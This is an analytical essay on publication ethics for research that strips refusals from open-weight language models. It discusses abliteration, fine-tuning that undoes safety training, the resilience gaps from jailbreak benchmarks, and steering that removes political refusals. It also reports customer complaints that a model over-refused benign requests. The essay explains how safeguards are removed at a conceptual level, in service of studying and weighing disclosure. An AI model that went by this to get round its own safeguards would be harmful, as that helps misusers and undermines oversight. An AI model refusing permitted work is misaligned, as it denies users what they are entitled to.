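These experiments fooled a classifier or a detector rather than editing weights, so they are only an analogy. They do suggest why a public record of attacks is useful. A developer who knew of only one refusal direction might protect it and consider the problem solved, and a record of repeated failures would give them reason to doubt that. But the experiments also suggest that many published attacks will never lead to a fix. Researchers have since built defenses on the refusal direction, so the hope of a fix had some basis. Still, the argument from release decisions seems stronger, because it holds even if nobody ever finds a good defense. Knowing that refusals can't be made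 to last matters to a developer deciding whether to release the model.

### Releasing the tools as well

The best argument for publishing the code as well as the finding comes from Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI, who released the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025. The toolkit combines existing ways of removing refusals with tests of what the model does afterward.

Dombrowski and colleagues built the toolkit because they found no sign that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models with the safeguards removed. Meta reported that it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 contained a brief safety evaluation. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1 or its other models. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba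 had removed the safeguards before testing. When developers don't run a test, outsiders have to, and working software helps them much more than a description of the method. A free toolkit also makes it harder for a developer to claim that the test is too much trouble.

The toolkit measures compliance by asking 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and uses StrongREJECT to judge the answers. It measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but draw on related expertise. For each one, it records which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that would have refused to answer still gets a score. The toolkit estimates capability by multiplying the compliance rate by the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The safety gap is how much that estimate rises when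 the safeguards are removed.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to five Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Across the models, removing the safeguards raised compliance with the dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

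An example using the two accuracy figures shows why the gap grows. For simplicity, it assumes that both models comply with 4% of requests before their safeguards are removed and 95% afterward.

| Model | Accuracy | Capability with safeguards | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama (1 billion) | 55% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Largest Llama (405 billion) | 85% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

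With safeguards on, the two models look almost equally harmless. In the real data, the original models' scores also stayed roughly flat as size increased, except for one 70-billion-parameter model that complied more than the others. A developer who tested only the finished product would conclude that a model 400 times larger was no more dangerous. The difference appears only after someone removes the refusals, which is the main reason to want tools that remove them.

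The gap probably widens with scale because larger models answer more questions correctly. If compliance is close to zero before removal and close to complete afterward, the gap is roughly the model's accuracy. The accuracy figures also include lucky guesses, since random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% becomes 40% and 85% becomes 80%. The largest model's corrected score is about twice the smallest's, so the uncorrected scores understate the difference in knowledge.

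Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. Both families had only ordinary safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how wide the gap would be in a model built for tamper resistance. The result for the 405-billion-parameter model also depends on fine-tuning alone, because they couldn't abliterate a model of that size with their setup.

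Even in this release, Dombrowski and colleagues published the dangerous questions for the compliance test but not the answers, which they considered an information hazard. Correct answers could directly help someone cause harm, whereas the methods for removing refusals were already public. So the decision to release the toolkit depends on the same premise as the 2024 ethics statements.

### Already possible, or now easy

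The premise holds only if a new method gives misusers nothing important that they didn't already have. It could fail, for example, if the method produces a better stripped model. Dombrowski and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked their models harmless trivia questions. A language model acting as judge typically rated answers from the fine-tuned models 10 to 30 percentage points below those from the originals, while abliterated models did about as well as before. Abliteration may therefore have produced better stripped models than fine-tuning, as well as being cheaper.

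Fine-tuning did less damage to larger models, though, and other studies found less damage. Nikolić and colleagues reported that fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, and Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did little harm to a model's general abilities. A skilled person could probably have made a good stripped model by fine-tuning in 2024. Abliteration mostly helps people who would have fine-tuned badly or not at all.

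Many more people can now remove a model's safeguards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that this used to take time and deep expertise, and that recent tools have automated abliteration. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once work for a senior data scientist at a leading lab and that now anyone with a cheap laptop can do it. He probably exaggerates how hard it used to be, since uncensored models were already circulating in 2023. But it has become easier, and the automated tools build on a published method.

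A defender of publication can reply that most users of stripped models never needed to strip one, because one skilled person can alter a model and upload it for everyone else to download. This was already true in 2023, so an easier method did little for people who only download models. It probably did more to increase the number of models that get stripped and to shorten the wait after each new release. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, draws a related distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but Woodward sees that as different from unrestricted distribution on a mass scale. On this view, hosting finished models matters more than the paper, although the paper made them easier to produce.

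### Small steps that add up

Suppose that ten papers appear, each reducing the effort needed to remove a model's refusals by 20% from the previous paper's level. After the tenth, the effort is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of what it was, yet each team could truthfully describe its own reduction as marginal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about a series of model releases. Because each team compares its method with what earlier papers made possible, "it was already possible" can justify every step toward a result that nobody would have approved at the outset.

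It would be unfair to hold each team responsible for the whole 89%, because a team that withholds its paper prevents only its own step, and perhaps not even that if someone else publishes the same idea a few months later. This seems quite likely for the refusal direction, since the method is simple and several groups were extracting similar directions in 2023. Withholding the 2024 paper might have delayed the method somewhat, but probably not by years.

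That argument is a good defense of a single team, but not of a conference, a funder or a large laboratory, which makes decisions about many papers and can influence their total effect. For these institutions, the relevant comparison is between publishing the whole series and publishing only some of it, and the small effect of each paper doesn't show that the total effect is small.

The benefits of publication can add up too. The April post describes its result as "an additional data point" on how brittle safety training is, and a consensus needs many of those. But developers learn far more from the first few demonstrations that refusals are easy to remove than from the tenth. Meanwhile, the tenth simplification of the method may reach more new people than the first, because more people have little skill than have a lot. The case for publishing in full is therefore good for the 2024 paper,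 which found something new about how refusal works, and for a measurement of what a particular model can do without its refusals, but poor for a paper whose only result is a slightly higher attack success rate on models whose refusals everyone already knows how to remove.

### When the models get stronger

The other weakness in the argument is that it was made about the models of 2024. The harm that a publication adds can be broken down roughly as:

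added harm ≈ extra people who get a stripped model × share who misuse it × harm each can do with it

The argument that this was "already possible" concerns the first term. It may be as true today as it was in 2024, but the last term has grown, so a few extra people matter more now that each of them gets a more capable model.

Stokel-Walker reports a recent measure of that growth from Anthropic, which found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, removing its safety restrictions made it comply with every harmful request. Exploits for known flaws are of limited use against up-to-date browsers, so the 12% is not a rate of successful break-ins. But it is no longer safe to assume, as the 2024 paper reasonably did, that a model without its safety restrictions can do little damage.

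Andy Arditi, the paper's first author, sounded less certain in November 2026, when he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The remark comes in a passage about whether a hosting site should allow abliterated models, not whether to publish the research, so it isn't a retraction of the ethics statement.

The 2024 decision to publish can still be defended against the charge that its reasoning has expired. Arditi and colleagues said in the paper that the risk could soon become significant, and that existing safeguards were not enough to prevent misuse of open models. Any developer who has released a stronger open model since then could have known that its refusals could be removed. If that model is dangerous without them, the decision to release it did more harm than the paper, and fine-tuning would have removed the refusals even if nobody had found the refusal direction.

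This answer is less convincing for a new and easier method published today. In 2024 the most dangerous open models had yet to appear, and a warning could still affect whether and how developers released them. A method published now can inform decisions about future models, but it also works on capable models that people have already downloaded. It is too late for a warning to affect the release of those models, so publication can only make them easier to misuse.

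## The case for withholding the method or not writing the paper

If a new method makes existing models easier to misuse, researchers can publish less about it. Some report their findings but withhold the code, prompts or altered models that would make the method easy to use. Javier Rando, who studies attacks on language models, would rather many of these papers weren't written at all, mostly because readers learn so little from them.

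### An early partial release

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model so that it refused only 5 of 783 harmful questions, down from 744. Meta had described its safety training at length without discussing this kind of attack. In a forum post about the work, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), the researchers urged Meta to reconsider releasing powerful models.

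They thought their work could do harm if someone got hold of their altered model or copied the experiment to make another. To prevent the first, they kept the weights within their research group. To make the second harder, they withheld the training data and the exact method. They did publish the general technique, the cost, the refusal rates, the scores on two tests of ability and a selection of the model's harmful answers, and they offered the test questions on request. The post argues that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to convince a reader.

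That seems right for Meta. A company that trains language models can fine-tune one without instructions, so it could have checked the claim in an afternoon. But a competent engineer with bad intentions could have done much the same, so the secrecy is unlikely to have delayed anyone for long. The technique was standard, and another group, working independently at the same time, had published similar results on smaller models. The following July, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning methods removed the safety training from a newer model of the same size in 45 minutes.

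Keeping the altered weights private was easier to justify, since readers could evaluate the claim without them, but the benefit was probably still small. According to the post, other people had already released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with anything, and these answered most of the harmful prompts the researchers tried.

Some readers thought the post revealed too much. One commenter had found the same weakness and told nobody, because they thought it was wrong to draw attention to a safety problem without offering a solution. Someone replied that somebody first had to show that safety training didn't survive fine-tuning. The commenter's rule makes sense when a solution is likely to arrive soon. Nobody had a solution for open weights, so following the rule could have meant staying silent for years while companies kept releasing models.

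### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, worked out a much more detailed policy of this kind in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models using 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. Each model received the requests in plain words and then in versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. A group of language models judged the answers.

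The main result is the resilience gap, which is how far a model's rate of safe answers falls under attack:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate for plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

The judge labels every answer safe or unsafe, so the gap also equals the rise in unsafe answers. Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The ASR alone would have given only the 18.65%, which includes the unsafe answers the models gave without any jailbreak.

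The gap varied widely around that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, but three of the five larger ones had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Those models might have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge might have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

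They published some of the material behind these results and kept the rest for auditors and researchers whom MLCommons authorizes.

| | Published | Kept for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how they work | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts, code and settings |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; results by hazard and by attack category, averaged over all models | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
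| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | Its component models, their instructions and its thresholds |

MLCommons keeps the attacks private because the prompts could help people misuse models and because developers could train on them. A developer who knew the prompts could teach a model to refuse those and little else, which would improve its score without making it much safer. Similarly, a developer who knew which models make up the judge could tune answers to score well with them.

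Maple and colleagues took all their attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They tried various documented settings of each attack on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Publishing a list of the attacks with their best settings would save an attacker a good deal of trial and error. A patient attacker could work out the same list without the paper, so the marginal risk of misuse from publishing it is real but limited.

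### Why each disclosure counts as irreversible

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to disclose as irreversible, because a published result can't be taken back. They also judged each piece of material by the worst harm it could realistically lead to rather than by the typical harm. There is good reason to lean toward caution, since MLCommons can still publish a table next year if it withholds it now.

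This reasoning assumes that waiting does little damage, which isn't always true with open models. A developer that doesn't know about a weakness may release a model in the meantime, and nobody can recall that either. Lermen and colleagues were trying to influence a release decision of this kind, and they might have lost the chance if they had waited until they were sure that publication was safe. Irreversibility is a much better argument for withholding a finished attack than for withholding the news that an attack works.

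For each hazard, Maple and colleagues asked how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content has any lawful use, how skilled the likely misusers are, and whether they lack information or materials. Weapons capable of mass harm were a particular concern because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and the need for specialist knowledge is a major barrier to misuse. For these weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models.

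They scrutinized child sexual exploitation just as closely, since it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but came to a different view. Child-safety experts told them that results for each model would be valuable to organizations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. The decision to publish therefore depends on whether people outside the companies can use the results to protect others, as well as on how severe the harm is.

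MLCommons hasn't published those results yet because one of its member organizations proposed that anyone who publishes a named model's score for a particular hazard should include a margin of error, since results this sensitive should be accurate. Version 1.0 can't provide a margin of error for any category.

Part of the problem is the small number of requests. If a model gives an unsafe answer to one of the 24 plain requests in a category, its rate is 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 20%. Even the averages can depend on a handful of answers. The 1.56% figure for plain requests about violent crime corresponds to three unsafe answers out of 192.

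The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On a sample that people had labeled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. At those error rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers as unsafe, even if all of them were safe. It marked only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark than on the labeled sample, perhaps because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct a particular model's score or give it a reliable margin of error.

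Withholding inaccurate scores protects developers from unfair comparisons and readers from false ones. This reason for secrecy lasts only until the scores are accurate, but the risk of misuse grows as they improve, because more accurate scores are more useful to someone looking for the model most willing to help with a particular crime. That is presumably why Maple and colleagues expect to withhold the weapons results even after the measurements improve.

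### Applying these rules to changes in a model's weights

The benchmark covers only prompts and explicitly excludes changes to a model's weights, so its release rules apply to refusal removal only by analogy. But abliteration works on open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally, and Maple and colleagues say the risk of publishing is especially serious for such attacks.

A paper on abliteration that followed the same rules might explain how refusal works and report how often the altered models complied on average. The researchers would withhold the altered models, the code, the settings and any breakdown of compliance by model and hazard. Russinovich (2026) took a similar approach in *Fool's Gold*, a study of a defense against refusal removal. He released code and numerical results but withheld the altered models and the attack specifications, and he acknowledged that the public code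 alone would not reproduce his findings.

The analogy is weakest on whether a finding can be separated from its method. A benchmark can report that role-play jailbreaks are effective without printing one that works. But Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing a single pattern largely stops a model from refusing, and anyone who understands that finding already knows most of the method. They could have withheld their code, but they couldn't have given the evidence for their explanation without revealing the intervention. The same is true of fine-tuning, where the finding is that further training on compliant answers removes refusals.

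Withholding the tools would still have made the method less convenient for people without much expertise, but only until someone with the necessary skill wrote another version and gave it away. That is unlikely to take long for a popular method.

Withholding results for individual models would also achieve less for refusal removal than for jailbreak prompts. Some models in the MLCommons test resisted jailbreaks well and others did not, so a list of the weak ones would help an attacker choose. But many models comply with almost everything once their refusals are removed, so an attacker would choose among them mainly by ability, which public leaderboards already measure.

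Delaying release is a milder form of withholding. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which tests defenses for AI systems that use software tools, released its testing software and method immediately but is withholding the full set of attacks until the archival version of the paper appears. A delay gives defenders time to act, but it helps less when the weakness is in model weights that people have already downloaded.

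### What outsiders can no longer check

The main objection to withholding the method is that other researchers can't repeat the work or find its mistakes. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, one attack used a small Qwen model to write its prompts, and that model was also one of the eight being tested. The prompts may have worked unusually well on that model, making it look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the test. They reported it and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. No outsider could have caught the overlap, because the list of attacks is secret.

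Maple and colleagues also failed to reproduce some of the success rates in the papers from which they took their attacks. They suggest that the original authors may have defined success differently or tested models that were easier to attack. Both explanations are plausible, but a mistake in reimplementing an attack would also produce a lower rate. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the code and settings.

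In the work on Llama 2, the forum post gives 618 refusals out of 783 (79%) for the original model, and a later version of the paper gives 744 (95%). The change doesn't affect the conclusion, since the altered model refused almost nothing either way. But a reader can't work out why the baseline changed without the questions and answers.

The usual remedy is to give trusted reviewers access. MLCommons keeps the prompts, answers, human labels and scores so that authorized auditors and researchers can examine them. This is much better than asking readers to trust the numbers without any check, though how much better depends on who gets access. The only review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues mention so far was by a member of MLCommons, and an outside critic would be a more convincing check.

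Large security conferences allow authors to withhold code in some cases, though some researchers fear that reviewers will reject a paper without it. USENIX, which runs one of the main annual security symposiums, expects authors to share their materials by default but accepts ethical concerns as a possible reason not to. Authors can put sensitive files in a permanent archive with restricted access, as long as they make the rest public. The submission template for ACM CCS, another leading conference, goes further by listing the danger of releasing adversarial methods too early as a valid reason for withholding them. It also encourages authors to supply redacted or partial versions.

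So the rules allow authors to withhold material, but they make it the harder choice. At USENIX, authors must justify what they withhold when they submit the paper, and if the reviewers disagree, the authors must share the material or lose their place at the conference. A team that releases everything doesn't face that risk. This may push undecided researchers toward full release, even though nobody intended the rules to settle questions of safety.

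Keeping attacks private also hurts defenders. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that describes the open collection JailbreakBench, notes that researchers have hesitated to share jailbreak prompts and the answers they produced, and argues that defenders could use them as a first set of examples for training models to resist jailbreaks. Similarly, a commenter on the Llama 2 post accepted the reasons for hiding the technique but asked for the test questions, which would help safety researchers more than an older, flawed set.

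Maple and colleagues reasonably answer that people can train models on open prompts until the scores mean very little. But a benchmark can serve both purposes if it has two sets of prompts. MLCommons took its requests from an ordinary safety test that has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, some public for practice and others private for the official score. Researchers who study refusal removal could divide their harmful requests in the same way. The requests are usually far less dangerous than the answers, so publishing half of them would add little risk.

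Withholding code may also protect less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rebuilds published jailbreaks as working programs, in some cases from the paper's text alone. If software can do this reliably, authors who want to keep a method from spreading will have to leave it out of the paper as well as the code repository, which would leave very little to publish in many papers on refusal removal.

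### Rando's case against another jailbreak paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando says he thinks jailbreak research has turned into a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for years to improve accuracy. Authors take models already known to be vulnerable, change a known attack slightly, and report a success rate five points higher. Rando asks them to consider, before they start, whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one. He sees little academic interest in the latter.

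His best evidence is that researchers testing a model's robustness still use GCG, an early attack that adds an optimized string of text to a request, and rarely use its slightly stronger successors. If the purpose of an attack is to evaluate safeguards, and evaluators ignore the improvements, then the improvements haven't served that purpose.

Rando compares this with the history of the buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker take control of a program by putting more data into its memory than there is room for. After a famous article explained the technique, he argues, researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations. The important contributions were fundamentally new ways to exploit the flaw and defenses against it. The comparison is helpful but a little generous to the older field, because programmers could fix a particular buffer overflow once they knew about it. Nobody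 knows how to repair a language model in the same way, so jailbreak researchers have more reason to keep studying the same weakness.

In the ICLR Blogposts version of the essay, Rando welcomes papers that break a model or defense its makers claim is robust, find a new kind of vulnerability, or examine threats to new kinds of system. He lists "latent-space interventions", meaning changes to a model's internal activity, among recent examples of new vulnerabilities. The first paper on the refusal direction therefore passes his test easily, unlike a later one that applies a slightly better edit to the same sort of model and reports a slightly higher ASR.

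The case against such a successor is even stronger than the case against a new prompt attack. Nobody claims that ordinary safety training can withstand changes to the weights, so breaking it again doesn't disprove anyone's claim. Existing methods can already raise compliance to around 95%, which often leaves little room for improvement. A lead of a few points may also be an artifact of the test, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two jailbreaks can depend on how many attempts each one gets.

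The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* passes this test. It built directly on the earlier work, but its evidence for several refusal directions changes what researchers believe about refusal, regardless of its effect on the success rate. A paper that defeated a model built for tamper resistance would also pass, because it would show that a defense people might rely on doesn't work.

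Rando's test can be too strict when a paper is valuable because it helps someone make a decision, rather than because it explains something. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work that had removed safety training from smaller models by fine-tuning. They mostly showed that this also worked on the largest Llama 2 chat model, with one rented processor and less than $200. A researcher interested only in new vulnerabilities might have called that incremental, but the model's size and the price of the attack were what mattered to a company deciding whether to release its next model.

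### Replies to Rando

Rando's essay answers several objections from colleagues. One is that people are poor judges of their own work and tend to think that theirs is the paper worth writing. He accepts this and suggests that researchers consult colleagues and outside reviewers while they are still planning a project. The timing matters for refusal removal because a team that has spent months on a better method has a strong incentive to publish, and the method exists even if the paper never appears.

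Other colleagues defended incremental work, arguing that it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems. His reply is reasonable for an experienced researcher with many options. A student may learn a lot by repeating a known attack and improving it a little, but can do that without publishing a new tool.

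Jailbreak papers may have helped make commercial chatbots more robust, but it's hard to see the same progress in open models, where a simple edit still defeats ordinary refusal training. Rando agrees that deployed systems have become harder to jailbreak, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components around the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to deal with those components.

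Researchers also have incentives to write attack papers despite Rando's advice. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to work only once, under conditions its authors choose, while reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Each new model is also a new target, especially for refusal removal, where an author can run an existing method on the latest open model and have new results within days.

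The imbalance is less clear at AI venues, where much of the research on refusal appears. The count there was 332 attack papers to 297 defense papers, compared with 189 to 90 at security venues. NeurIPS, where Arditi and colleagues published, had more defense papers than attack papers. The counts also depend on which reviews Zhang chose, since several cover a single type of attack. Zhang wants better rewards for defense, not fewer attack papers, and considers that a young field may need to understand the threats first, though research on removing refusals by simple weight edits has surely passed that stage.

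Rando judges papers by how much readers learn from them, not by how much harm they might enable. A small improvement on a known edit may fail his test yet add little risk. The paper he would most like to see would break a defense everyone thought was sound, and misusers would want its method most because they would have had no other way to get past that defense. Researchers should still write that paper, but they would also have the strongest reason to follow MLCommons and share the working attack only with reviewers, at least until developers who had planned to rely on the defense have had time to reconsider.

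## The view that removing refusals is not an attack

Many people who make or use models with refusals removed disagree with both supporters and opponents of publication, who treat refusal as a safeguard and its removal as an attack. They see refusals as an unwanted restriction in software that runs on their own machines, and removing them as an ordinary modification. On this view, a reported attack success rate of 95% describes a successful repair, and the word "attack" is misleading.

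### Changing one's own copy

In computer security, an attack usually makes a system do something that its owner doesn't want. The term is a fair description of jailbreaking a commercial chatbot, since the company runs the system and has decided what it should refuse. It fits abliteration badly, because the person who edits an open-weight model has downloaded it with the developer's permission, runs it on their own hardware and wants the result.

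Developers also publish weights partly so that other people can build on them. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) quotes a July 2026 letter in which Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own. Huang was defending open models in general, and he also thought openness would lead to better safeguards. Still, a developer who invites people to adapt a model to their work can't easily object when some of them decide that its refusals are in the way and remove them.

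The usual scores fit this view as well as the opposing one. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, gave altered models 100 harmful instructions and used a word list to count how many they refused. The paper treats a low refusal rate as a sign that the removal worked, then defines the attack success rate (ASR) as 100% minus the refusal rate. A model that refuses 5 of the 100 instructions has a refusal rate of 5% and an ASR of 95%. Both numbers give the same information, but the name of the second suggests that removing refusals is an attack.

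Replacing the word "attack" with a better one doesn't settle whether removing refusals is harmless. Removing the speed limiter from one's own car isn't an attack on the car, but other people on the road may still want a rule about it.

### Weidmann's case

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration and counts refusals to check the result. He called safety alignment "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine."

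Explaining his reasons to NPR, Weidmann described a language model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He called criminals' use of such models "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools." He objected that a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, decided what was acceptable, which he said created a stifling intellectual climate. He also worried that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, it would "lock in power structures forever."

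The argument about power is the most serious of these, because it holds even if every refusal is sensible. A developer can run its own model without refusals, so refusals restrict the public but not the developer. Models with their refusals removed only partly correct this imbalance. They don't give anyone access to the stronger closed models, and criminal gangs can get them as easily as dissidents can.

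The comparison with a search engine is less convincing. A search engine finds pages that other people have written, whereas a language model composes an answer for one person's situation and can keep helping as a plan develops. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to the idea of making a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. The cheerfulness may come from ordinary training, which often makes chatbots too agreeable, rather than from abliteration, but in either case a model that encourages the user does more than supply information.

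### Work that refusals get in the way of

Some people have good reasons to ask for things that models refuse. Companies hire security testers to break into their own systems, and the code these testers write can look the same as a criminal's. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Hunter said that police might use such a model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

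Content moderation creates a similar need. A platform that wants software to detect threats or extremist recruitment has to train it on many examples, and a model that refuses to write a threat can't supply them. There is little evidence that moderators use stripped models this way. *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the home page of a startup called Abliteration, lists moderation work and synthetic data among the uses of its product, but the company sells access to stripped models, so it has an interest in promoting these uses.

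The best-documented need comes from safety research itself, since Souly and colleagues, and later Mu, needed models without refusals for their measurements.

Young argues that refusals impede social science research that simulates human thinking or studies bias. For example, a model that won't express prejudice will give misleading results to a researcher simulating how prejudiced people answer a survey. That is plausible, but Young's tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and harmful instructions, so they don't show that models with their refusals removed simulate people any better. Fafuła found that abliterated models became more optimistic about share prices, and an edit that shifts a model's judgments could distort a simulated survey too.

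Many users find that models refuse too much. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, customers complained that it declined benign requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). Fable 5 is a closed model, so these customers couldn't remove its refusals, but some may have looked for an open model without any. Their complaints are good evidence of demand for models that refuse less, but much weaker evidence of how much legitimate work refusals prevent, since a frustrated customer may only have to rephrase the question or try another model.

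### Removing political refusals and keeping the rest

The word "censorship" fits best when a model avoids politics. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found censorship in all of them, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. A model downloaded from abroad may therefore come with another country's political limits.

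*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested whether a user could remove a model's political refusals and keep its safety refusals. The researchers gave three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The models often responded to the political questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the government's position instead of declining. The researchers counted all of these as refusals and used a language model as the judge, since a word list would have missed many of them.

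The researchers then looked for a pattern that distinguished the models' internal activity on political questions they refused from their activity on ordinary questions they answered, and steered each model away from it.

| Model | Political questions refused, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 80 billion parameters | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
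| Reasoning model, 4 billion parameters | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| Chat model, 4 billion parameters | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

The largest model went from refusing 314 of the political questions to 81, and it still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests. This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal can be separated in at least one model. They could not be separated in the small chat model, where steering meant to affect only politics raised the ASR on harmful requests from 1% to 45%.

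García-Ferrero and colleagues think that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one combines them. They may be right, but they compared only one large model with two small ones, and the large model also has a different architecture.

The 99% also calls for caution. The researchers tried eight versions of their method on the large model, and only one reached that figure. With the other seven, the model refused between 81% and 92% of the harmful requests. The successful version also removed more political refusals than any other, so it may be the best one, but somebody should repeat the result on other models. With only 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. The harmful requests were also in plain words, so the test doesn't show whether the steered model resists jailbreaks as well as it did before steering.

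Steering also lowered the large model's score on a set of engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, though its other scores changed much less. The researchers measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were true. They did find that the models had learned a good deal about the topics they avoided, including different points of view. But if a model has learned only one side of a story, removing its refusals will just make it present that side more readily.

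Other experiments suggest that some kinds of refusal are easier to separate than others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, after researchers removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were unsuitable for reasons other than safety, such as being incomplete or impossible to answer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together did not capture refusal in general contexts in two small models.

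For most users who complain about refusals, the important distinction is between false refusals and justified ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing the safety direction almost eliminated false refusals, but refusals of harmful requests also collapsed. This makes sense if false refusals happen because the model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones. Both kinds of refusal would then come from the same reaction, so an edit that removes that reaction can't remove only the false ones.

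### What a high score records

If removing refusals is a repair, tests of it should use requests that the model was wrong to refuse, but most use harmful ones. Wright reports one such test by Anthropic, whose researchers abliterated GLM-5.3. On three collections of dangerous requests, where a higher score means more reliable refusal, the original scored about 90% and the altered copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. A security tester could infer from these scores that the altered model would probably help with a difficult job. But almost nobody, including most security testers, would want a model to answer these requests from strangers.

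People on Weidmann's side can fairly reply that "harmful" is often a matter of opinion, and that some legitimate requests for attack code may look exactly like those in the test. This argument is harder to apply to the terrorism benchmark described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, because some of its prompts begin with the user declaring an intention to cause mass harm, and refusing those is not excessive caution.

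The word-list method makes it even harder to read the scores as evidence of repair. Young notes that a model can mention safety and still give a usable answer, which the list would count as a refusal. The list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a helpful answer to a legal question could also count as a refusal. Someone who wants useful answers would want the model to warn about the law where it matters, but a tool that minimizes this count can lower it by removing the warning.

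García-Ferrero and colleagues report both how many unwanted refusals disappeared and how many wanted ones remained, which is a better way to demonstrate a repair. By that standard, the edit to the large Qwen model was a fairly successful repair. Ordinary abliteration is not a repair, because it removes both kinds of refusal.

### Who else gets the model

A company can check a security team's identity before giving it a less restricted model. A public download site generally can't check everyone who might use a model with its refusals removed, so a model posted for security teams is available to everyone else too. Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity expert who objects to mass distribution, told Stokel-Walker that a site offering such models freely is "a natural magnet for the bad guys." He suggested discussing the problem with Hugging Face, the largest such site in this debate, and didn't claim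 that the models had no legitimate use.

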